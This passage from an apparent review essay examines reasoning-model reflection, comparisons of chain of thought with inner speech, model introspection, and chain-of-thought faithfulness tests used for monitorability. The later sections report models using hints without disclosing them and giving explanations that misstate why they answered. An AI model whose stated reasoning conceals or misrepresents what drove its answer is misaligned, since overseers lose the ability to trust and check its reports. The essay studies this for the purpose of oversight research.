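Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might have been more useful. *FoE* (2026) similarly argues that the first solution a reasoning model writes is the best.

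The checks may still be useful, since a good check will mostly confirm first answers if most of them are correct. A better measure is how many errors remain without the reflection. Kang and colleagues tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached its first answer. This used 29.9% fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the easiest set of problems, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of these errors may have occurred because the small model that decided when to stop mistook an intermediate result for an answer. But the extra tokens may be worthwhile when the last few errors matter.

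Surprisingly, training on reflections mainly improved models' first answers. Kang and colleagues took long, correct solutions and made six versions of each, cut off after the first to the sixth statement of the answer. They then trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the versions with the most reflection did 4.05 points better than those trained on the versions with the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. In two other models, reinforcement learning improved first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points but increased the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1. Even training on solutions in which the reflection corrected a mistake did not make models better at correcting mistakes.

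Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective solutions expose a model to several approaches to the same problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first try. Their definition of a first try may also explain part of the result. If a model checks an intermediate step and fixes it before stating any final answer, they count the repair as part of the first try, whereas Gandhi and colleagues would count it as verification or backtracking. Checks may therefore help mostly before the model has reached a complete answer.

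Other studies define reflection by its wording. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which aims to reduce unnecessary checking, counts a step only if it refers explicitly to the model's own reasoning, as in "I may have made a mistake". A calculation that tests an earlier result without such a reference would not count. Estimates of how much reflection is useful can differ just because researchers count different things.

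Researchers can also test which reasoning steps matter by changing them. For ten questions, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced individual steps with incompatible ones and let the model continue. Each step scored high if replacing it consistently ruined a successful solution and low if the model usually succeeded anyway. The average score was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed the steps that seemed dispensable. Many steps evidently contributed little, and the paper gives repetitive self-monitoring as an example. But a check that finds no mistake will always look dispensable in a successful solution, so this method can't show how valuable the same check would be in a solution that was going wrong.

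### Conversations within a trace

Some reasoning traces read like an argument between several people, which Kim and colleagues call a "society of thought". When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it wrote a new version and then criticized it for changing the original meaning: "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original."

Kim and colleagues had another model label self-questioning and shifts of perspective in reasoning about 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without R1's reasoning training, and about 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the rates were higher than for its ordinary counterpart by 46 points for self-questioning and 38 for shifts of perspective. These comparisons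 control for the problem and the length of the trace, so longer traces alone don't explain the differences.

DeepSeek-R1 had more of these exchanges on harder problems, whereas Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier ones. Both findings can be true, since a model may question itself a lot before reaching its first answer to a hard problem and then have less to add afterward.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the exchanges improve reasoning by intervening in a small model trained on R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features. One feature was active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation in conversation. The researchers amplified or suppressed this feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles.

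| Surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Amplified | 54.8% |

Amplifying the surprise feature also added about two question-and-answer exchanges and nearly six verifications per trace. This feature was unusually effective, but randomly chosen conversational features also improved accuracy, by about four points more than features unconnected with conversation.

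This is good evidence that something associated with a conversational style can improve reasoning. It is weaker evidence that self-questions help, because the intervention changed many things at once. In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gain to the extra verification, subgoal setting and similar behaviours, and leave the rest unexplained. The model may have improved mainly because it became less likely to settle on its first idea, which helps in Countdown, where most first ideas are wrong.

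In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained small models to imitate either conversations between several characters or ordinary monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. Both groups then received reinforcement learning on Countdown. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on conversations solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. For Llama, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model without either kind of imitation training eventually caught up with the conversational one. As it improved, its output came to include questions, shifts of perspective and disagreements, with question-and-answer exchanges appearing first.

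The conversations contained disagreement and different characters as well as questions, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. Disagreement is a good candidate because an objection, unlike a question the model immediately answers with "yes", gives it a reason to look for another solution.

### When a check does some work

Prompting a model to reconsider can greatly change how often it answers correctly. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers let a model answer, then reopened its reasoning with the word "Wait" and had it answer again, repeating this several times. On some problems, the model went from no successes in 20 samples to a success rate of almost 100% within a few rounds. On others, the rate stayed the same or fell. The model could write up to 1,000 more tokens after each "Wait", so the gains may have come from the extra reasoning rather than from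 the prompt to doubt the answer.

Whether reconsidering helps a model depends partly on how good its first answers are. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compared the effect of reflection across HotpotQA questions of different difficulty.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that reflection helped on questions people had rated easy only when most, but not all, of the model's sampled answers were wrong. On hard questions, reflection usually helped unless every sampled answer was already right, in which case it did harm. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that is always right can only get worse. Nobody knows in advance which answers are right, but disagreement between samples would be a reasonable sign that a question is worth reconsidering.

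The kind of reflection also matters. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* found that models mostly do shallow monitoring after they reach an answer. When prompted for richer reflection, the models fixed 69.3% of the cases they had previously failed to correct. But the test used only known failures, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the same prompt would make wrong. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that reflection raised the pass rate on an open-ended task, but that models usually repeated the same kind of mistake.

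A checking question is most likely to be useful when it leads to a test that the answer could fail. A computer can provide the test by running a program, or the model can do the test itself, for example by comparing a Countdown result with the target. Without such a test, "Is that correct?" after a finished answer is often only a stylistic habit, because the model tends to reuse the reasoning that produced the answer and reach the same conclusion. The wording seems to matter much less, since "8*35 is 280 which is too high" is a good check without being a question.

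## How far the comparison with inner speech holds

Engineers often compare a model's written reasoning to inner speech, and some have designed systems based on this comparison. Premise 2 is true only if the written reasoning does for the model what inner speech does for a person, which is a stronger claim than that the two look alike.

### Who makes the comparison

ReAct is a prompting method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a drawer in a simulated house. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced it, citing Vygotsky for the idea that verbal reasoning helps people regulate what they do. Their example is a cook who has no salt and decides to use soy sauce instead. On simulated household tasks, Google's PaLM model succeeded 71% of the time when it wrote thoughts between actions and 45% when it only acted, using the best prompt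 for each.

The comparison with inner speech is about function, and the result fits it. But the model picked up the habit of writing thoughts from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is nothing like the development Vygotsky described. Writing thoughts also gave the model more text to compute with.

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares inner speech with the whole language model rather than with its chain of thought. On this view, a language model is a poor candidate for a complete mind because it has no lasting goals, no memory from one conversation to the next, and no imagination in which to try things out. It could instead be one part of a larger system, doing what inner speech does in a person. Buckner takes a list of these functions from the philosopher Andy Clark, which includes labelling things to make them easier to remember, directing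 attention, coordinating plans, and putting an idea into a form that one can revise.

In an experiment Buckner cites, adults who had to repeat sentences became worse at getting their bearings when they needed to combine the shape of their surroundings with another kind of cue, such as the colour of a wall. Words may have been helping to combine the two kinds of information.

Buckner's proposal gives little support to premise 2 for a chatbot that only reads and writes text, because such a chatbot has no other parts for the words to coordinate. The proposal applies better to agents that combine a language model with cameras, tools and stored notes. Buckner's list of what models lack describes early models such as GPT-3, and Buckner accepts that developers have since added some of the missing parts.

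Google's Inner Monologue robot is one such system. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action worked, and a language model reads these reports and writes the next step. A person can also add instructions. When the robot failed to lift a block and received a hint that the block was too heavy, the language model wrote a new goal, to "find a lighter block". Buckner reports that the system outperformed two other robot controllers on a variety of tasks. However, much of its monologue came from other components or from people, so its success shows that plain language is a convenient way to pass information between the parts of a machine, but is weaker evidence that a model benefits from talking to itself.

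In another system Buckner describes, Tree of Thoughts, a model writes several possible next steps and rates them, and an ordinary search program decides which to continue. GPT-4 used it to play the Game of 24, in which you combine four numbers to make 24. It solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 7.3% without help. The search program keeps track of the abandoned attempts, whereas a person doing the puzzle silently would have to remember them and would probably start writing them down.

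### GPT-4o and children with blocks

Liang and colleagues compared what GPT-4o and children talk about. They ran their simulation of a child alone with building blocks eight times, and each time GPT-4o produced 20 short responses with no further input. They then calculated the share of its utterances in each of ten categories, and did the same for two groups of children aged three and four from earlier studies. One group of 32 had a set goal, such as copying a model, and received help. The other group, 18 children in Turkey, played freely.

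| Groups compared | Correlation across the ten categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and children with a set goal | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o and children playing freely | 0.93 |
| The two groups of children | 0.13 |

The two groups of children hardly resembled each other on this measure, so the task seems to affect it more than the speaker does. Like free play, GPT-4o's prompt set no goal, which is probably why its output resembled the talk of the children playing freely.

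The 0.93 correlation is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because with only ten categories, a match on one very large category can produce a high correlation even if the others match poorly. Descriptions of the surroundings or the task, such as "so many toys!", made up 48.8% of GPT-4o's utterances and were common among the children playing freely. GPT-4o asked and answered fewer questions than these children, and praised or encouraged itself more. Liang and colleagues suggest that it produced so many descriptions because it learned from writers, who have to describe scenes for readers who can't see them. That reason doesn't apply to a child talking about toys they are looking at.

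A bigger problem is that GPT-4o had no blocks, so nothing it wrote could help it build anything. The evidence that private speech helps children concerns task difficulty and performance, and a simulation without a task can't test either.

Liang and colleagues also point out that a prompt describing a child alone in a room may simply lead a model to write a story about one. So they asked an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, to recall lists of items in order, using prompts that didn't mention self-talk. With lists of 100 to 300 items, the model added remarks such as "its a more challenge", but with seven items it added none. This resembles the way children talk to themselves more when a task gets harder. But the test was exploratory, and stray remarks in broken English could also mean that the model's output was becoming incoherent.

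Liang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Mann and Gregory asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 whether it had inner speech. Its answer was yes, and it passed some of their tests, but it was inconsistent at judging whether made-up words rhymed. Mann and Gregory concluded that such behaviour was not enough to attribute inner speech to the model. That seems right, because a model can learn to write about an inner voice from the many people who have described theirs.

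### Solution times and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared effort instead of content. They gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem and compared how long people took with how many tokens the models wrote. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem. Sums were the least demanding for both people and models. The most demanding were puzzles that involve working out how one coloured grid became another and applying the same change to a new grid.

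Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correlates with people's times at 0.57 on average among problems of the same kind, and at 0.97 between kinds. The second figure is based on only seven averages. The first is more informative, and it means that the length of R1's reasoning accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times on similar problems.

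The study timed people's answers, though, not their inner speech. Someone could solve a grid puzzle mostly by looking at it and picturing the change, and still take longer on a harder one. De Varda told the McGovern Institute that the models' output looks "as if they were talking to themselves", but that the computation probably isn't in language. The models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. The research came from the laboratory of Evelina Fedorenko, who argues that people don't need language to think, so it would be odd to read it as evidence that people and models both think in words.

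Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the length of a model's reasoning to see whether the reasoning tokens affected its accuracy (*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*). They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the seven kinds of problem, and in one condition they removed the reasoning entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, whereas people took longer on the double-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern whether or not they need the extra text.

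Hu and Wang tested gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version at three settings for reasoning effort. The correlation between kinds of problem stayed at about 0.89 at every setting. However, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so those problems were a weak test of whether the correlation holds as reasoning effort changes.

Their comparison of easier and harder arithmetic problems is more useful. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more when a problem had more digits, more numbers or a carried digit, or was a subtraction instead of an addition. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was written in digits but not when it was written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A general habit of writing at length wouldn't produce these differences, though training could have given the models a habit of adjusting length to the type of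 problem.

Hu and Wang also cite an experiment on models that had learned by imitating a reasoning model's output. The imitating models' token counts correlated less strongly with people's times than the original models' did, averaging 0.34 instead of 0.64. This counts somewhat against Vankov and colleagues' explanation, because models that learn purely by imitation should be good at copying the lengths of examples.

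Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that people and models solve problems in the same way. A walker and a bus both take longer on a longer route, though they move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues have replied to similar criticism that the likeness is in what a problem demands, not in the steps that solve it. This weaker claim is reasonable, but it isn't enough for premise 2.

Tasks where putting thoughts into words does harm would offer a more telling comparison. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) reports that chain of thought can make models worse at tasks where thinking makes people worse. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, since reasoning usually helps both people and models with hard problems. But the cause could lie in the tasks. If a pattern is hard to describe, any system that tries to describe it may do badly, even if words serve different functions in people and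 models.

### Silent speech and written working

A pupil's written working for a long multiplication is more like a model's chain of thought than inner speech is. It is visible and step by step, and the pupil reads it back to continue. Comparing it with a chain of thought is therefore a good way to test supposed differences between people and models. If a difference disappears when the person works on paper, it was a difference between silent and written thinking.

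Vygotsky traced inner speech to conversation, while a model first learns its self-questions by predicting text. Learning by imitation doesn't make the words less useful, just as pupils' working in long division is no less useful because they learned to set it out by copying worked examples. A more important difference is when the words become useful. A child whose parent asks where the blue piece goes hears the question while looking for the piece, so it has a use from the start. A model first learns to write "wait" as something people write, and reinforcement learning later favours the occasions when it helps. A familiar phrase in a trace is therefore weak evidence that it serves its usual purpose.

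Inner speech is addressed only to the person who produces it. Prompted reasoning is part of a reply to a user, so it resembles the working in an exam, which the pupil writes partly for the examiner. A reasoning model's trace is closer to rough work that nobody is supposed to mark. People write both kinds, so writing for someone else doesn't set models apart. It does affect what the text is likely to contain, because people explain more and admit less when they expect a reader.

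*Condensed inner speech* works because people still have in mind whatever they leave out. A model can leave out only what it can compute again from the rest of the text, which suggests it needs to spell out more. Written working also has shorthand, such as the small 1 carried above the next column in addition, and practised pupils skip steps they can do in their heads. The Qwen model skipped steps in a similar way when it stopped writing comments about failed attempts at Countdown.

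Buckner describes a more extreme case, in which researchers trained models to write rows of dots instead of written reasoning. The models got 94–100% right on two sets of artificial problems that they couldn't solve without the dots. Buckner compares the dots to the "um" of someone thinking hard. The comparison is suggestive, but a person could pause without saying "um" and go on thinking, whereas each dot gives the model computation it wouldn't otherwise have.

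This is part of a larger difference in memory outside the text. People who stop talking to themselves still have their goals, mental images and wordless hunches, whereas a model has only its text. Someone halfway through a long multiplication is in a similar position, because if you rub out a line they have to work it out again. But they still remember that they were multiplying, and why, which a model would also lose if somebody deleted the question. Agents that save notes and read them later have something more like a lasting memory, although it is still mostly text.

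Reward can also shape a model's wording directly. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the finished R1, even though this slightly lowered performance. Other people cannot reward the wording of someone's silent speech because they cannot hear it. A coach can suggest a phrase, but can judge only what the athlete does next. Schools, however, can reward written working. They give marks for method, so a pupil who did the sum mentally may write out the steps afterwards to earn them. Those steps could be correct even if the pupil did not use them to reach the answer.

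Finally, psychologists have to rely on people's reports of their inner speech, and these can change with the method used to collect them. Developers can read a model's trace, even if users can't, and can delete a line to see what changes. A pupil's written working has the same advantage, but reading it doesn't reveal what the pupil did mentally, just as reading a model's trace doesn't reveal what happened in its layers.

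### When a self-report counts as introspection

People also use inner speech to think about themselves, as when someone asks, "Why am I so annoyed?" A model can write the same kind of question about its own workings, and its answer will usually sound plausible. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. Their definition doesn't require consciousness or a direct view of the state.

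Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way to do. They conclude that the description mostly imitates what human writers say about their work, so it fails the test.

The second case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The model can't look up the setting, and the researchers changed it between conversations, so the training text couldn't supply the answer. When they asked the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals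 on Earth" and answered that the temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered that it was high.

Here the setting affected the sentence, the sentence affected the model's reasoning about it, and the reasoning led to a correct report. Comșa and Shanahan therefore accept this as a minimal case of introspection. They say the model's judgments were not always right and that they were not trying to measure its accuracy. They add that a reasoning model could do the same in a chain of thought hidden from the user.

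An obvious objection is that anyone who read the sentence about relentless hordes could also guess that the temperature was high, in the same way the model did. We ordinarily expect introspection to give people some advantage over an observer. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately leave this advantage out of their definition of introspection, because some theories hold that people also work out their own states much as they work out other people's. But an overseer hopes to learn something from a model's self-reports that isn't already apparent from its output, and a report of this kind adds very little.

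Comșa and Shanahan describe one experiment that does look for such an advantage. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the models predicted it better than they predicted other models' behaviour. The effect was small and appeared only on short tasks.

Comșa and Shanahan also acknowledge that someone could give one model's conversation to a different model, which would continue as if it had written the earlier part. The second model's report about that part might then describe a state it was never in. They ask for the sentence and the judgment in a single response, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone could also swap the models halfway through a response. People forget and misremember their thoughts, but one person can't take over another's half-finished thought.

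In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) argues that two reports can both be unreliable without coming from similar processes. Jessica is replying to a common defence of model self-reports, that people are often wrong about their own thinking too. Jessica adds that words like "reasoning" and "intention" have meaning for us partly because we can sense whether we are really doing these things or just going through the motions. The first point is good even if one rejects the second. Human error is a reason to check people's reports as well, and it is no evidence that a model's reports are accurate.

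### What people and models lose without words

The fairest test of premise 2 is to remove inner speech from people and written reasoning from models, then compare how much their performance drops. Blocking inner speech didn't noticeably hurt people's performance when the task itself reminded them what to do next. Removing a model's reasoning altogether also made little difference on most of Vankov and colleagues' tasks. Removing it matters much more when the model needs one result before it can start on the next, as when Claude Opus 4.5 had to use a sum to look up a chemical element.

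Inner speech and a model's written reasoning both matter most when something has to be kept for the next step. This part of the comparison has the best support, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's text sounds like somebody thinking aloud. A person who can't use inner speech can tap a finger or picture the next move instead, but a model that can't write has only its fixed stack of layers. On long problems, a model is therefore likely to depend on its text more than people depend on inner speech. How long a problem has to be before this happens varies with how well the model can solve problems without chain of thought.

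Other parts of the comparison have much less support. Inner speech may help people persist at a boring task, but none of these experiments showed that a model's self-encouragement has a similar effect. They also don't show that a model's self-questions develop as a child's do, or that these questions give the model special knowledge of itself.

Premise 2 is easier to defend if it compares a model's reasoning with written working instead of inner speech. But it then gives weaker support to the conclusion about oversight, because a pupil's working may be how they got the answer, or something they added for the examiner afterwards.

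## Whether stated reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer

A pupil who copies the answer to 15 × 12 from a neighbour can still write 150 + 30 = 180 underneath. The working is correct, but it is unfaithful because the pupil didn't use it to get the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier definition, under which reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

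*Plausibility* is how convincing the reasoning looks to a reader. The copied sum is plausible but unfaithful.

*Correctness* is whether the steps are right. A pupil who thinks that 15 × 2 is 20 and writes 150 + 20 = 170 has given a faithful account of a wrong calculation. A teacher can learn more from this working than from the copied sum, because it shows where the pupil went wrong.

*Completeness* is whether the stated reasoning includes everything that mattered. Suppose the pupil did work out 180, began to doubt it, and kept it only after seeing the same number on the neighbour's page. The working describes a real calculation but leaves out the glance that made the pupil keep the answer. No explanation can mention every influence, so researchers have to decide which omissions make reasoning unfaithful. Most tests on models check for omitted influences that changed the answer.

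### How well people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported small experiments on whether people know what influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when interviewers asked about it directly.

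In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". When they later had to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, such as "My mother uses Tide". When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of students who reported an effect was higher than the number the pairs could have influenced.

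Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they made a choice work out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would, rather than consulting a memory of their thinking. Their explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Someone prompted to name a detergent by a word pair about the moon may instead say that their mother uses that brand, because that seems a more sensible reason.

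They also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter, Norman Maier, casually set one cord swinging, and people then typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord hadn't.

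Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to misreport the causes of their behavior, so these experiments don't show how often people do this in everyday life. Their own predictions about what would influence the participants were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision process, not whether they know the process itself. A shopper may know that they compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt softest, without knowing why it seemed softest.

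More recent experiments give more support to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films that differed on nine features. The participants then estimated how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared these estimates with the weights that best explained the choices. The average within-person correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only slightly.

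Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, guessed the weights less accurately than the participant did, so people apparently know something about their decisions that an observer can't infer. But participants were much less accurate about whether they had used particular mental shortcuts. The task also made the relevant features obvious, whereas a shopper has no reason to think about which pair of stockings is on the right.

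### Thinking aloud and giving reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that reports go wrong when researchers ask about things people never attended to, because people then have to infer an answer. They expected more accurate reports if people said what they were thinking during a task, while those thoughts were still in short-term memory. Afterwards, people may have forgotten them, especially if they have done many similar problems.

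Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbal report. At the first, people say words that are already in their minds, such as "carry one" during a sum. At the second, they put something non-verbal into words, such as an image of where a jigsaw piece goes. At the third, they do something extra, such as picking out certain kinds of thoughts or giving reasons for what they do. In this theory, reporting should change how people do a task only if they are asked for information they wouldn't otherwise attend to. Saying what is already in mind may slow them down a little.

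They also thought that specific reports deserve more trust than general ones. Someone who answers yes to "Did you split the problem into parts?" could be guessing. If they immediately name a part that fits both the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, they probably remember splitting the problem.

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) reports a test of the theory on 24 students, in which thinking aloud was less neutral than the theory predicts. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy at adding three three-digit numbers by 14 percentage points, perhaps because people need their inner speech to remember partial results. But it raised accuracy at choosing the better of two gambles by 20 points, which the theory didn't predict. Each figure came from only six people. Thinking aloud had no reliable effect on anagrams or on puzzles about visual patterns.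 In all four tasks, students forgot or invented a substantial amount when they reported their thinking after solving a problem.

A 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best supports Ericsson and Simon. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy, though it tended to make people slower. People performed better when they were told to describe or explain their thinking. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but others have found similar results. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, people who thought aloud did about as well as a control group on trick questions that tend to prompt quick wrong answers.

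Asking people to explain themselves can change the process that the explanation is supposed to describe. The same effect helped pupils learn about the heart when they explained each sentence to themselves. A pupil who says why the septum is there may be working it out for the first time, so the explanation doesn't show that they understood it while reading. Explaining can also distort a decision, because someone who has to give reasons may choose the option easiest to defend.

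A model writes its chain of thought before its final answer, but this order doesn't prove that the model needed the reasoning to decide. The order makes the chain of thought look more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards, though a prompted chain of thought is often also an explanation for the user. Researchers can't compare it with a silent version of the same process, because each written token becomes part of the model's input. They therefore test faithfulness by changing the prompt or the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer.

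### The hint test

The hint test resembles the detergent experiment. Researchers add a cue that they expect to influence the model, then look for it in the model's explanation:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue added to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. They select the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested.
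4. They read the reasoning in those cases, usually with the help of another model, and count how often it says that the cue influenced the answer.

Reasoning that doesn't mention the cue implies that the model would have given the same answer without it. The first step shows that the model answered differently without the cue, so the reasoning left out something that affected the answer.

In a hypothetical test, researchers ask a model 200 questions without a cue, and it picks the option they plan to suggest on 20 of them. They ask the other 180 again with a cue suggesting that option, and the model switches to it on 60. In 15 of those 60 cases, its stated reasoning describes using the cue, so the simplest faithfulness score is 15/60, or 25%.

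Some of the 60 switches may be accidental, though, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the researchers repeat the 180 questions without the cue and the model switches to the same option 10 times. Then the cue probably caused only about 50 of the 60 switches. The reasoning behind an accidental switch can't be expected to mention the cue, so the score should leave those switches out. If all 15 admissions came from the remaining 50, the score is 15/50, or 30%.

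The test covers only questions on which a cue changed the answer, so the scores of 25% and 30% don't measure how often the reasoning is faithful in general. Even when a model admits using the cue, it may misstate how. For example, it might write that it used the professor's opinion to check its answer when the opinion had determined the answer.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023, using ordinary models prompted to reason. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes their cues, which included suggesting a wrong answer and reordering the options of multiple-choice questions. Lanham and colleagues add that the models' final answers followed the bias while their reasoning gave a different explanation. This is worse than omitting the bias, because it misleads the reader about the cause of the answer.

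Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when these models relied on a hint, their stated reasoning disclosed it less than 20% of the time, though the rate varied by model and hint. The paper also cites work that found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning on correct answers may therefore improve faithfulness, but it doesn't specifically reward mentioning a hint that leads to the answer.

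### Measuring what else the reasoning leaves out

A hint test does not assess the rest of the reasoning. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, therefore combined it with a measure of completeness called verbosity. Several strong models listed the factors needed to solve each question, and another model merged the lists. A judge model then checked how many of these factors appeared in the reasoning that the tested model wrote without a hint, and whether the reasoning it wrote with a hint mentioned the hint.

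On the combined score, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 78.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, got 68.8%. QwQ 32B got 67.3%, compared with 42.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model from the same developer. The differences were largest when the cue was unethically obtained information.

Verbosity, the second half of this score, is different from faithfulness and is better treated as a measure of how much the reasoning contains. A model could mention every factor on the list without using any of them, or it could lose marks for solving the problem in a way that the other models did not.

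Meek and colleagues also looked at cases in which the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67–76% of the total, and in many of them the reasoning didn't mention the cue, which they regard as hidden unfaithfulness. But the omission would be unfaithful only if the cue had affected the model without changing its answer, for instance by making it less confident.

### Cutting the reasoning short or planting a mistake

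Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model uses its stated reasoning by changing that reasoning. In their truncation test, they cut off a chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. If the answer after the first sentence matched the answer after the full chain, the later sentences probably didn't determine it. In their corruption test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. If the answer changed, the model had presumably been using what it wrote.

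In one of their problems, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6% instead, which wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The model had evidently been following the written calculation.

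Both tests used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the table, a score of 0 would mean that changing the reasoning never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Truncation score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
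| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

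Reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the questions in any of the three science sets. It also affected the model's answers to logic questions, though it hardly improved accuracy there. So a model may rely on its reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't help.

On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than the largest model to change its answer after reasoning. On addition problems, models relied less on their reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues therefore describe larger models as less faithful.

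That conclusion is too strong, because a score based on changed answers depends partly on how much the model already knows. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two answers can differ on at most 8% of questions, however it uses the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the measure. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but that reasoning could still describe the model's internal calculation.

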